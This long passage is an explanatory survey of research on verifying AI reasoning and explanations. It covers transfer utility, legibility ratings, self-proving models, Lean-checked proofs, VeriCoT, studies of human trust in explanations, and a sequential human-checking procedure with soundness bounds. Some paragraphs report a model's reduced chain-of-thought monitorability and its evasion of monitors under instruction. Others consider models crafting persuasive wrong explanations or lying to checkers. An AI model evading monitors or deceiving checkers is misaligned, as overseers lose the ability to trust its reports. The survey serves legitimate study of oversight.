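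The study covered 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models, on mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic problems. Transfer utility had a correlation of −0.39 with accuracy. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model, at 81 percent, but ranked 11th for transfer utility. However, Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the most accurate and ranked first for transfer utility, and DeepSeek-R1, which was about as accurate, ranked third. The correlation was weaker, at −0.17, when calculated from only the 12 models' overall ranks. Some more accurate models write less helpful reasoning, but not all do.

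Helping a weak model finish a task is also different from exposing errors. Roytburg and colleagues asked weak models to judge solutions, some of them wrong. On logic problems, the weak checkers wrongly flagged solutions less often when the models that wrote them had higher transfer utility, but they did not catch a larger share of the errors. Both measures improved with higher transfer utility only on mathematics.

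The checkers also did better on planted errors than on errors the model had made itself. For mathematics solutions from GPT-OSS-120B, a score combining how many errors the checkers caught with how often their flags were right was 0.83 for planted errors and 0.47 for the model's own. Studies that plant errors may therefore make checking look easier than it is.

Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026), in *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, use "verifiability" in yet another sense. They mean the percentage of questions on which a model given another model's reasoning reaches that other model's answer, whether or not the answer is right. Across 28 pairs of models, this percentage averaged 96.6 percent on GSM8K and about 81 percent on multiple-choice questions about science and common sense.

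High agreement can be dangerous when the sender is wrong. Aggarwal and colleagues had each sender rewrite its correct reasoning to include a subtle, fatal error. The corrupted reasoning misled receivers on 49.2 percent of the GSM8K problems they had answered correctly without help. The rate ranged from 15 percent for a version of DeepSeek-R1 as sender to 77 percent for Phi4-Reasoning. Some of the difference may reflect how well each sender followed the instruction, since about a quarter of the corrupted texts in a checked sample were incoherent. The researchers also instructed receivers to use the supplied reasoning, which is nearly the opposite of asking them to check it.

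### Ratings of legibility and coverage

Having one capable model rate the text directly takes fewer resources. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) use two scales from 0 to 4. Legibility is whether the user could follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether it contains every important step needed to reach the answer. They tested the ratings by garbling some chains of thought and deleting parts of others, which lowered the scores as expected.

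With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the rater, five models from 2025 scored 97 to 100 percent of the maximum for legibility and 95 to 99 percent for coverage. These ratings barely distinguish DeepSeek-R1 from GPT-OSS-120B, although the two models ranked third and eleventh for transfer utility. A strong rater can fill in a missing step and overlook that a weaker reader could not. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the rater's ability determines which steps a model can skip without a lower rating.

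The ratings cover only right answers and don't require sound reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, a model correctly calculates that a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4 has a hypotenuse of 5. It then rejects this result, applies an invented "Newton's law of triangles" and gets 2.92, but still gives 5 as its final answer. The text gets full marks on both scales because it contains the necessary reasoning and a reader can follow it. These marks make sense because the ratings are meant to detect hidden or unreadable reasoning, but a person checking the answer would have good reason to object.

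### The strongest models of late 2026

There is less evidence about the newest models, and it mostly concerns their chains of thought. In *Capable yet Parsimonious*, Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning text from GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. They could not confirm that the text matches the models' actual reasoning. Astra's text was the shortest and explored the fewest alternatives. On competition mathematics, it typically contained 27 distinct pieces of reasoning, compared with 60 for Sol and 96 for Opus.

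In one problem, Astra subtracted two equations and wrote "(b-c)(a+b+c-3)=0 so sum3", meaning a + b + c = 3. This step is valid only if b and c are different, a condition that Sol and Opus both stated but Astra left out. A strong reader will easily supply the condition, but a weaker one may not know whether the step is allowed.

Luo and colleagues gave the reasoning to other models, without the final answer. Strong recipients did almost as well with Astra's text as Astra did. Weaker ones, particularly Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano, fell further short, though they still did better than without help. In some cases the text contained the right answer and the weaker model gave a different one. With text from Sol or Opus, every recipient did almost as well as the model that wrote it. The texts differed in content and style as well as length, so the experiment doesn't establish that brevity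 caused the difference.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use Astra's chain of thought, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI says its findings about the model evading monitors come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade them.

These results don't show whether Astra's explanations to users are harder to check. A model can reason in shorthand and then write out a full solution, much as a translator can make a solver's work readable. None of these studies repeated the balanced test on Astra's final explanations.

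### What the measures leave out

The measures treat a convincing wrong explanation very differently. Suppose a model argues that Shawna's father is 75, when he is 45:

| Measure | Effect of the wrong solution |
|---|---|
| Evaluators' false acceptances (Wen and colleagues) | Rise if evaluators accept it |
| Balanced score (Zhu and colleagues) | Falls if raters accept it |
| Transfer utility (Roytburg and colleagues) | None, because the measure uses only correct solutions |
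| Verifiability between models (Aggarwal and colleagues) | Rises if the receiver also answers 75 |
| Legibility and coverage (Emmons and colleagues) | None, because the ratings cover only correct answers |

Only the first two measures test whether a reader catches the mistake, and they use the explanations a model happened to write. A model that tried many arguments for 75, or trained against the rater, might find a more persuasive one. The deliberately corrupted reasoning in Aggarwal and colleagues' study comes closer to such an attack, but each sender wrote only one version per question and got no feedback from the receiver. So none of these measures sets an upper limit on how often the most persuasive wrong explanation would succeed.

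Most of the raters were also small models. A stronger rater might reject many of the explanations that GPT-4.1-mini wrongly accepted, while a hurried person might wrongly accept more.

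## What can a computer program guarantee as the checker?

Tests on people and small models can show that some wrong explanations fool them, but can't show that no others will. If the verifier is a computer program, its designer can sometimes prove that no explanation of a wrong answer will pass, as with the program that multiplies the proposed factors of 8051. The guarantee covers only what the program checks, so the user still has to make sure the program checks what she wanted to know.

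### Models that prove their own answers

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes training self-proving models. Such a model answers a question and then proves to a fixed program that the answer is right, either by sending a single proof or by responding to the program's queries.

The program, V, must be sound in the classical, worst-case sense, meaning that it accepts any wrong answer with at most a small probability s, even if the prover has read V's code. An ideal, honest prover could get every right answer accepted, but a trained model will fall short, so Amit and colleagues define the model's verifiability as an average, the probability that V accepts its answer to a question drawn at random from a given distribution.

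Measuring verifiability doesn't require an answer key, only a count of how often V accepts. The count also sets a lower limit on accuracy, because if V accepts a share β of the model's answers, at least β − s of all its answers are right.

### The greatest common divisor of 212 and 159

The greatest common divisor of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both. Suppose a model answers that for 212 and 159 it is 53, and offers the numbers 1 and −1 as its proof. The program checks that

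- 212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53, so 53 divides both numbers;
- 212 × 1 + 159 × (−1) = 53.

The second line shows that no larger number divides both. Any number that divides 212 and 159 also divides 212 × 1 + 159 × (−1), which is 53, so it can't be larger than 53.

The program needs both checks. If it tested only for common divisors, it would accept the answer 1, which divides every whole number. If it tested only the sum, it would accept 212 with the proof 1 and 0, because 212 × 1 + 159 × 0 = 212. With both checks, the program rejects every wrong answer, whatever proof comes with it, so s is zero. The program is also complete, because by Bézout's identity the right answer always has such a pair of numbers.

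Two numbers are enough to prove that no larger common divisor exists, so the checker doesn't have to search for one. The statement "I looked for a larger common divisor and found none" would be useless as proof, just as a similar statement was for the claim that 8053 is prime.

The program could easily compute the greatest common divisor itself, without a language model. Euclid's algorithm, a method of repeated division, finds it for any two numbers up to 10,000 in fewer than twenty steps. Amit and colleagues chose the task to find out whether a model can learn to prove its answers at all.

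### Training a model to convince a program

In transcript learning, one of the two training methods tested, the model imitates examples of correct answers paired with proofs that the program accepts. For common divisors, an extended version of Euclid's algorithm supplies the proofs.

For harder problems, it can be easier to start from the proof and construct the question. For example, 2² × 3 × 11 × 61 is 8052, and a test shows that the next number, 8053, is prime. The factors of 8052 make it possible to prove this without searching for factors of 8053. Dividing 2⁸⁰⁵² by 8053 leaves remainder 1. Dividing the exponent by each of the primes 2, 3, 11 and 61 gives 2⁴⁰²⁶, 2²⁶⁸⁴, 2⁷³² and 2¹³², and none of these leaves remainder 1 when divided by 8053. This combination is possible only if 8053 is prime, and a computer can check these remainders with fewer than a hundred multiplications. Amit and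 colleagues suggest training a model on primes constructed in this way, but they warn that it may learn patterns specific to the construction instead of a general skill.

In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model writes its own answers and proofs, and training makes it more likely to produce output similar to what the program accepts. This needs no examples, but the model must already succeed sometimes, so the researchers began with transcript learning. They say developers have since widely adopted the method under the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In many of these later uses, the program only compares the final answer with a known one, which a user can't do for a new question.

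The experiments used a very small model, with 6.3 million parameters, and tested it on 1,000 new pairs of numbers up to 10,000:

| Training | Right answers | Answers the program accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not tested |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

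The program never accepts a wrong answer, so every shortfall in the last column is a failure of completeness. After plain transcript learning, the model gave the right answer but no valid proof for 38.5 percent of the pairs. Learning to write proofs lowered its accuracy by only about one percentage point, a very small legibility tax.

The best results came from having the model write out some steps of Euclid's algorithm before the proof, although the program receives only the final pair of numbers. The models could also prove answers that take more steps than their training examples had shown, so they had learned more than how to carry out those steps. Verifier feedback needed four million rounds of training, compared with 100,000 for transcript learning.

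Amit and colleagues also proved that the number of examples needed for transcript learning grows at most with the square of the proof's length, under simplifying assumptions that real neural networks don't satisfy. Short proofs should therefore be easier to learn as well as to check.

Each kind of question needs its own program and, so far, its own trained model. Someone must also first work out what a proof looks like for that kind of question.

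### What Lean checks

A general proof language allows one program to check proofs about many subjects. The best known is Lean. Leonardo de Moura developed its first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code is correct, according to Lance Fortnow's blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

A Lean user writes definitions, a statement and a proof as computer code. A small core program, the kernel, then checks by fixed rules that every step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms. Other software, including a language model, can help find the proof, but the kernel must still accept the result. Unless the kernel has a flaw, it will reject an invalid proof, whether the error comes from a bug in that software or an attempt to deceive. To guard against flaws in the kernel, programmers have written separate checkers that apply the same rules.

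Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, so the axioms are easy to inspect. Most mathematics in Lean uses the same three axioms. The list also includes any gap that the author has marked "to be filled in later". An unexpected axiom is a warning, because any statement follows from a false axiom.

The theorem's statement still needs checking. If a Lean file's definition of a composite number doesn't require both factors to be greater than 1, Lean will accept 1 × 8053 as proof that 8053 is composite. Every step of the proof is valid, but the theorem isn't about composite numbers in the usual sense. Lean's conventions can also surprise a newcomer. For the natural numbers, it defines 3 − 5 as 0 and division by zero as 0. A theorem may also have conditions that nothing satisfies, which makes it true but means it doesn't apply to anything.

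The statement is easier to check for some theorems than for others. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude took 11 days to write a complete Lean proof, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. A reader can find out what it proves by reading one line about familiar operations.

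Lean also rejects correct proofs that leave out details, which makes it less complete as a checker. In *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow discusses a short proof that requires nᵏ × 2⁻ⁿ to be less than 1, where n is the length of the input. For k = 2, that fails when n is 2, 3 or 4. A mathematician ignores such cases, but a Lean proof has to deal with them. It must also show that a certain simple calculation runs fast enough. Fortnow had left this step out of his own account of the proof because it is so obvious, but it is very complicated to express in Lean. Language models have reduced this difficulty. Before he published the post, OpenAI released a Lean proof of a result he had used to illustrate it.

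### The proofs of VP ≠ VNP

AI-written proofs of a famous conjecture show what readers gain from a Lean proof and what they want beyond it. The conjecture concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. If the rows are (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both combine the same large set of products, but the determinant subtracts half of them, while the permanent adds them all. A fast method exists for computing the determinant, but in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that none exists for the permanent.

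Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), also by Fortnow, explains the exact claim. An algebraic circuit is a calculation made of additions and multiplications that can reuse its intermediate results. VP contains the families of polynomials that circuits of modest size can compute, and VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that the two classes differ, both with Lean versions. Anthropic's model proved that, for some constant c > 0, a circuit for the permanent of a large n × n table needs at least about

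2^(c × (log n)^(4/3))

operations. A polynomial such as nᵏ equals 2^(k × log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k × log n for every k, so no polynomial number of operations is enough.

The Lean versions establish that the formal theorems follow from their definitions. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) considers this a much higher standard than journals normally demand. He is a prominent complexity theorist, but writes that he understands little of the proofs so far. He can still reasonably believe the theorem because a sound verifier has checked the proof.

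Readers still have to compare the formal theorem with Valiant's conjecture. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Lean can't do this for them. The definitions here need more care than those in Fermat's Last Theorem. For example, if the formal definition of a circuit didn't allow it to reuse intermediate results, the theorem would have the same name as the conjecture but be weaker.

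The title of Anthropic's paper, quoted in Faisal (2026), *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, includes the words "over every field", which also need interpretation. A field is a number system with the usual four operations. In some fields 1 + 1 = 0, so adding and subtracting are the same, and the permanent equals the determinant. For those fields, the theorem has to use a different polynomial. If someone wrongly stated in Lean that the permanent is hard over every field, they could not prove it. Lean therefore offers some protection against statements that are too strong, but it would still accept a valid proof of a statement that is too weak.

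There are two formal versions, one of about 73,000 lines from Anthropic and one of about 440,000 from OpenAI. Having both helps because the same mistake is less likely to appear in both sets of definitions than in just one.

Aaronson expects critics to reject the proofs because of small differences between the Lean code and the written papers. A difference matters only if it changes what the theorem says, and then it may affect just part of the result. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes such a case. OpenAI had found a faster method for solving certain logic problems, which disproved a well-known hypothesis about how long they take to solve. The Lean proof gives a slightly weaker limit on the method's running time than the paper does. Anyone who needs the stronger limit has to check the paper's own argument.

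### What readers still wanted

Fortnow's post on VP ≠ VNP gives readers explanations that a Lean file doesn't. It summarises the idea of Anthropic's proof, which splits the problem into two cases. The proof handles one using the rank of a matrix and the other using diagonalization, an old technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list. The post also explains why the result doesn't settle the better-known question of whether P equals NP. Ordinary computer circuits may be much more powerful than algebraic ones, and the new proof offers no technique for dealing with them. Aaronson raised his confidence that P ≠ NP only from 95 to 96 percent.

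Even a person can check a proof without understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls that in 1985 his adviser, Michael Sipser, gave him a difficult handwritten proof to read. He spent many hours on it until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present the details, Sipser stopped him and asked for the intuition, and Fortnow had none to give. He only really understood the result years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof of it.

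The story came to mind because mathematicians were complaining about the writing in 712 papers that OpenAI had released that month. One of OpenAI's results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain equations. The proof came with a Lean version, but the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz describes the written account as not especially readable for human mathematicians, in a talk announcement that Aaronson posted in *Podcast about the Topic*. Fortnow replies to such complaints that people's early drafts are often badly written too, and that readers can now ask an AI model for help with a difficult step.

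When a proof is hard to read, people may write a simpler one. After the exponential-time result, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted proofs, aiming for simplicity rather than the best possible running time, and Fortnow recommends starting with O'Donnell's. Legibility still matters to people who want such proofs after Lean has verified the theorem, because they want to know why it holds and where else they could use the method.

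### Software that a program has proved safe

Statements about software are harder to match with what people want, because "this program is safe" has no single formal meaning. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project with the formal-methods company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

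All the libraries were already part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzz testing, which runs a program on huge numbers of inputs to see whether any makes it crash. A rare fault can escape such tests for years. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers automatically converted the tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a crash. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so testing could never cover them all.

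*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes proofs in Rocq, a proof language similar to Lean. While writing them, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including one in the library libexpat that could make a program write past the end of its allotted memory. Code with such a bug can't have a valid proof that it never crashes, so the guarantee can apply only after someone fixes the bug.

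EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees apply only to 239 entry points, the places where a test passes an input to a library. A program that uses a library in some other way may run code that the proofs don't cover. The proofs also assume a mathematical model of the Linux operating system and of RISC-V, a type of processor. They concern the compiled code that the processor runs, so a compiler bug can't invalidate them. However, the same library compiled for another type of processor is different code and would need its own proof.

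The most important limit is that the proofs show only that the test programs finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A library for decompressing files could satisfy this specification while returning the wrong contents for every file. Ruling that out requires a specification of the right output. OpenNET says Claude also used one in one case, when it proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, conforms to the format's published standard. Most software has no such standard, so somebody would first have to write down exactly what it should do.

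### Translating ordinary reasoning into logic

Most explanations are in ordinary language, which a program such as Lean's kernel can't check directly. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, use a language model to translate a chain of thought into logic, one step at a time, and a program called a solver to check the result. For each step, the system, VeriCoT, does the following:

1. The language model translates the step into a logical formula. If it fails after several attempts, VeriCoT marks the step as untranslatable.
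2. The solver checks whether the formula contradicts what earlier steps have established, or follows from it.
3. If it does neither, the language model looks for missing premises in the question, in a source document or in common sense, and translates those too.
4. The solver checks that the premises are consistent with the earlier steps and that the formula now follows. If it still doesn't, VeriCoT marks the step as ungrounded.

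In the paper's example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. A document says that children qualify for benefits if they are under 21 and live with their parent. The chain of thought says that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023, and concludes that he qualifies. Nothing in the question states how age relates to year of birth, so the language model supplies a premise:

for every person x and year y, age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x).

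Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, the step follows, and so does the conclusion. The user receives a list of the premises and can reject any that she doesn't believe. This is useful because a reader of ordinary prose can easily miss an unstated assumption. When Feng and colleagues turned off the search for premises, almost no chains of thought passed.

A step that put Charlie's age at no more than 15 would be consistent with the premise that Charlie is at most 18, since Charlie could be 14. The paper incorrectly says that the two would contradict each other. The solver would find only that the step doesn't follow from the premise, and the language model would then look for another premise to support it.

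Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on logic puzzles (ProofWriter), questions about US tax law (SARA) and biomedical questions (BioASQ). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, wrote both the reasoning and the translations. The last two columns follow from the paper's figures:

| | Accuracy of all answers | Accuracy of accepted answers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
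| ProofWriter | 75.8% | 94.1% | 56% | 11% |
| SARA | 80.0% | 87.0% | 17% | 10% |
| BioASQ | 81.4% | 84.3% | 26% | 21% |

VeriCoT's acceptance of an answer is good evidence that the answer is right on the logic puzzles. On the biomedical questions, it accepted wrong answers nearly as often as right ones, so its verdict is little help in telling them apart. It also rejected most right answers in law and biomedicine, usually because it couldn't find premises to support a step.

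### How a mistranslation defeats a sound solver

VeriCoT can accept a wrong answer even if the solver never makes a mistake, because the language model can mistranslate a rule. Suppose Dana turned 21 earlier in 2023 and lives with her parent. She doesn't qualify for the benefits, because the rule covers only children under 21. A chain of thought concludes that she does because she is no more than 21. If the language model translates the rule correctly, as age < 21, the solver finds that the conclusion doesn't follow. If the model writes age ≤ 21 instead, the conclusion follows from the mistranslated rule, and VeriCoT accepts the wrong answer.

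Such slips are easy to make. In the paper's worked example, the note beside the formula for "at most 18" reads "age <18". Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT can prove only that the translated reasoning follows from the translated premises. It can't guarantee that the translations are accurate or that the premises are true.

The language model may also supply false premises, because its task is to find whatever would make a step follow. Feng and colleagues therefore had a language model judge the premises. It rated 84 to 93 percent of the common-sense premises acceptable, depending on the dataset. This adds a learned verifier to the system, and the solver's soundness doesn't extend to that verifier's judgments.

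In a further experiment, the model could revise its reasoning after a failed check. The share of ProofWriter chains that passed rose from 45.2 to 60.1 percent, but accepted wrong answers also rose, from 2.7 to 6.0 percent of all questions on ProofWriter and from 2.0 to 3.6 percent on tax law.

VeriCoT may be more useful for selecting training data, where an occasional mistake does less harm. Feng and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to imitate Claude's reasoning. Its accuracy on ProofWriter was 51.1 percent when they trained it only on reasoning chains that had passed the check, and 47.3 percent when they picked chains at random. They didn't need to know the right answers to select chains with the check.

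### Explanations that a program can run

*TRUE* (Yang, 2026) treats an explanation as a set of instructions. Each step names an operation and the quantities it uses, without giving intermediate results or the final answer. An executor that hasn't seen the problem carries out the steps, using a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, to interpret them and ordinary software to do the arithmetic. Yang calls an explanation trustworthy if the executor reaches the right answer.

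To find Shawna's father's age, the instructions might be to multiply Aliya's age, 3, by 3 to get Shawna's age, then multiply that by 5. The executor gets 45, but it would follow the instructions from the false solution just as reliably and get 75. Yang's test catches such an error because it compares the result with an answer key. Without an answer key, a user learns only that the instructions lead to the model's answer. VeriCoT is meant to connect each step to the question, whereas Yang's executor isn't given the question.

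The test does show which explanations contain everything needed to reach an answer. Yang gave GPT-4o-mini 200 problems from each of six collections, using four styles of prompt, and counted how often the executor could reproduce the model's correct answers. The average was 98.1 percent for school mathematics, 95.4 percent for competition mathematics and 94.9 percent for predicting what a piece of code does. The style of prompt made a large difference on a set of varied reasoning puzzles, where the rate was 95.8 percent with an ordinary chain of thought but 45.7 percent when the prompt asked for a plan first.

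HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, had the lowest average, 38.5 percent. An executor can repeat a calculation from its instructions but can't work out a fact the explanation leaves out.

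## What can be guaranteed when a person does the checking?

A program such as Lean's kernel applies its rules the same way every time, so its designers can prove what it will reject. A guarantee for a human checker has to allow for people skipping lines, misreading numbers and accepting arguments because they sound right. Experiments suggest that these mistakes are common.

### When explanations help people decide

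In most experiments, explanations did not help people make better decisions when taking advice from an AI system, although researchers had long expected them to. In some, explanations led people to follow wrong advice more often. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer.

One of Fok and Weld's examples is a maze. If an AI system only claims that there is a way through, a person must either trust it or solve the maze herself. If it draws the route, she can trace it to check that it crosses no walls. As with the factors of 8051, a bad route doesn't show that no good one exists. If the question is which of three exits is closest, a route to one exit hardly helps. Fok and Weld expect that the shortest routes to all three would help, although the person would still have to trust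 that each one is the shortest.

An explanation that people can check is useful even when the AI system giving it is usually wrong. Suppose a person working alone labels 80 percent of images correctly, and an AI system labels only 10 percent correctly, but its explanations let her recognise every right answer. She accepts those answers and labels the rest herself with the same 80 percent accuracy, so she gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 percent right.

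Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In 24 of them, the explanations did not let people verify the answer. Many only highlighted the facts that had most influenced the system's prediction, for example about whether a defendant would reoffend. In 21 of the 24, the person and the AI system together failed to do better than either did alone. In the other three, they did better, but they also did so when people saw only the system's answer and its confidence. In the remaining five results, which include the maze task and trivia questions with supporting text, the explanations did let people verify the answer, and the pair did better than either did alone.

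The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they judged which explanations allowed verification. Tasks whose answers are easy to verify may also differ from the others in ways that affect the results.

### Convincing wrong explanations

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 online workers judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims, using Wikipedia, to fool readers. One group saw only the claims. The other groups also saw a ChatGPT explanation, ten Wikipedia paragraphs, both, or a pair of ChatGPT explanations, one arguing for the claim and one against it.

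| Shown with the claim | Accuracy where ChatGPT's single explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, participants were right 74 percent of the time with ChatGPT's explanation and 73 percent with the Wikipedia paragraphs, compared with 59 percent without help. They needed about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the paragraphs. But ChatGPT was right about 78 percent of the claims, so a participant who believed every explanation would have done better than the average participant who tried to judge them.

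When participants did reject a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT labeled as false the true claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation placed his death in Osterville, Massachusetts, and his grave in the Bronx.

A false explanation that is consistent contains no contradiction to alert the reader. For example, ChatGPT argued both for and against the false claim that Joe Torre ranked third in career wins among baseball managers. It repeated that he was third when arguing for the claim, and correctly said he was fifth when arguing against it. A reader who sees both arguments can tell that the ranking is in doubt, but she needs the records to settle it.

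These explanations came from a 2023 model. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati ran a similar test in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), using DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school but could not solve most of the problems. Each group had 25 people, and each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong.

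| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept more of both right and wrong answers. Their figures support this for one-sided arguments, but the full reasoning raised acceptance only of right answers. Each figure rests on about 100 judgments, so chance could explain differences of a few points, and even the seven-point drop in acceptance of wrong answers with two-sided arguments. Si and colleagues also found that two-sided arguments made people less likely to accept wrong answers, which makes the drop more believable.

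The participants also rated how well each text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They called the one-sided argument helpful in 83 percent of cases and the model's own reasoning helpful in 56.5 percent. A different model had written the one-sided argument after the AI had answered, so people's feeling that they understand a model is poor evidence that they do.

Two other recent experiments found that explanations increase trust more than discernment. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, registered their hypotheses in advance and tested 320 people. GPT-4o predicted whether students would pass a course or whether people earned more than a certain income. Its explanations made participants follow both right and wrong predictions more often, without noticeably changing the participants' accuracy.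 This fits Fok and Weld's argument, because no explanation could let a participant verify whether a particular student had passed.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. People corrected wrong advice 37.7 percent of the time with explanations and 40.0 percent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations did not help the 19 students whom Zhu and colleagues tested.

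However, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that some studies found that explanations with links to sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers, although few people inspected the sources.

### A procedure for human checkers

The participants in these experiments read an explanation and decided for themselves whether to believe it. In Zhang and colleagues' procedure, the person instead carries out specified checks and accepts the claim only if enough of them pass.

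The claim stays fixed throughout the review. The model first argues for it. The person then asks for one detail at a time, such as the record behind an entry in a schedule, and checks each one. She can also ask for clarification, but the answer does not count as evidence. She rejects the claim if a check fails or if she reaches the limit on rounds without enough evidence. The rounds are limited because people can check only so much before they tire.

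The guarantees depend on three probabilities:

- **q** is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly.
- **c** is the lowest chance that the person carries out a check correctly.
- **a** is the lowest chance that an honest model responds adequately, which means truthfully and with everything the person needs for the check.

If the claim is false, the person carries out the check correctly with probability at least c, and the claim then fails with probability at least 1 − q. It therefore fails with probability at least c(1 − q), and the chance that it passes is at most

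p = 1 − c(1 − q).

This bound allows for the worst case, in which the claim passes whenever the person makes a mistake. If q is 0.5 and c is 0.9, then p is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

The evidence for the claim starts at 1, and every passed check multiplies it by 1/p. The person accepts the claim when the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest chance of false acceptance she will tolerate. If δ is 0.05, the evidence must reach 20. With p = 0.55, each pass multiplies it by about 1.82, so it reaches 19.87 after five passes and 36.1 after six. She needs six checks, while someone who never made mistakes would need only five, because the evidence would double with each pass and reach 32.

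### The two theorems

Zhang and colleagues prove that if a claim is false, the evidence reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ, whatever the model does. The proof is like an argument about a gambler who starts with $1. In each round, she either loses everything or multiplies her money by 1/p, and her chance of winning is at most p. Since p × 1/p = 1, a round doesn't increase her money on average. If she stops when she reaches $20, her chance of getting there is at most 1 in 20, because otherwise she would end up with more than $1 on average.

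The rounds don't have to be independent. The person can base each question on earlier answers, and the model can adapt its answers to her questions. But the bound p must hold in every round, given everything that has happened so far.

The probability that the claim is true also depends on what share of the claims under review are true, so evidence of 20 doesn't make it 95 percent likely.

The second theorem concerns true claims and honest models. A check is certain to pass if the model responds adequately and the person makes no mistake, which happens with probability at least a × c. If she needs K checks, she accepts the claim with probability at least

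a₁c₁ × a₂c₂ × … × a_K c_K,

where the numbers below the letters identify the rounds. The soundness theorem does not use a, so it also covers a model that lies or refuses to cooperate.

### Why longer reviews reject more true claims

As Marla's tasting test showed, each extra check also gives a true claim another chance to fail. With q = 0.5, c = 0.9 and a = 0.99, the bounds are:

| Number of checks | Chance that a false claim passes them all, at most | Chance that a true claim passes them all, at least |
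|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 89% |
| 3 | 17% | 71% |
| 6 | 2.8% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 32% |

Suppose the person wants to accept at most 5 percent of false claims and reject at most 10 percent of true ones. She needs six checks to guarantee the first limit, but even one check is too many to guarantee the second.

More reliable checks make it possible to meet both targets. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, q is 0.2, the model always responds adequately, and c starts at 0.985 and falls by 0.001 each round as the person tires. The review then needs at least 2 checks to keep false acceptance within 10 percent, and at most 11 to keep false rejection within 20 percent.

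This procedure often rejects true claims, partly because one failed check ends the review. A rule that allows some failures, like Arthur's requirement that Marla get 40 of 50 cups right, could help. With the numbers in the table, the person could do 20 checks and accept the claim if at least 16 passed. She would then accept a false claim at most 1.9 percent of the time and reject a true one at most 5.9 percent of the time, provided that the table's bounds still held after a failed check. Zhang and colleagues' theorems cover only reviews that end at the first failure.

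Longer reviews also leave less time for each check. To represent this, Zhang and colleagues use the formula

c = f(e, ξ) × exp(−ℓ / r(ξ)),

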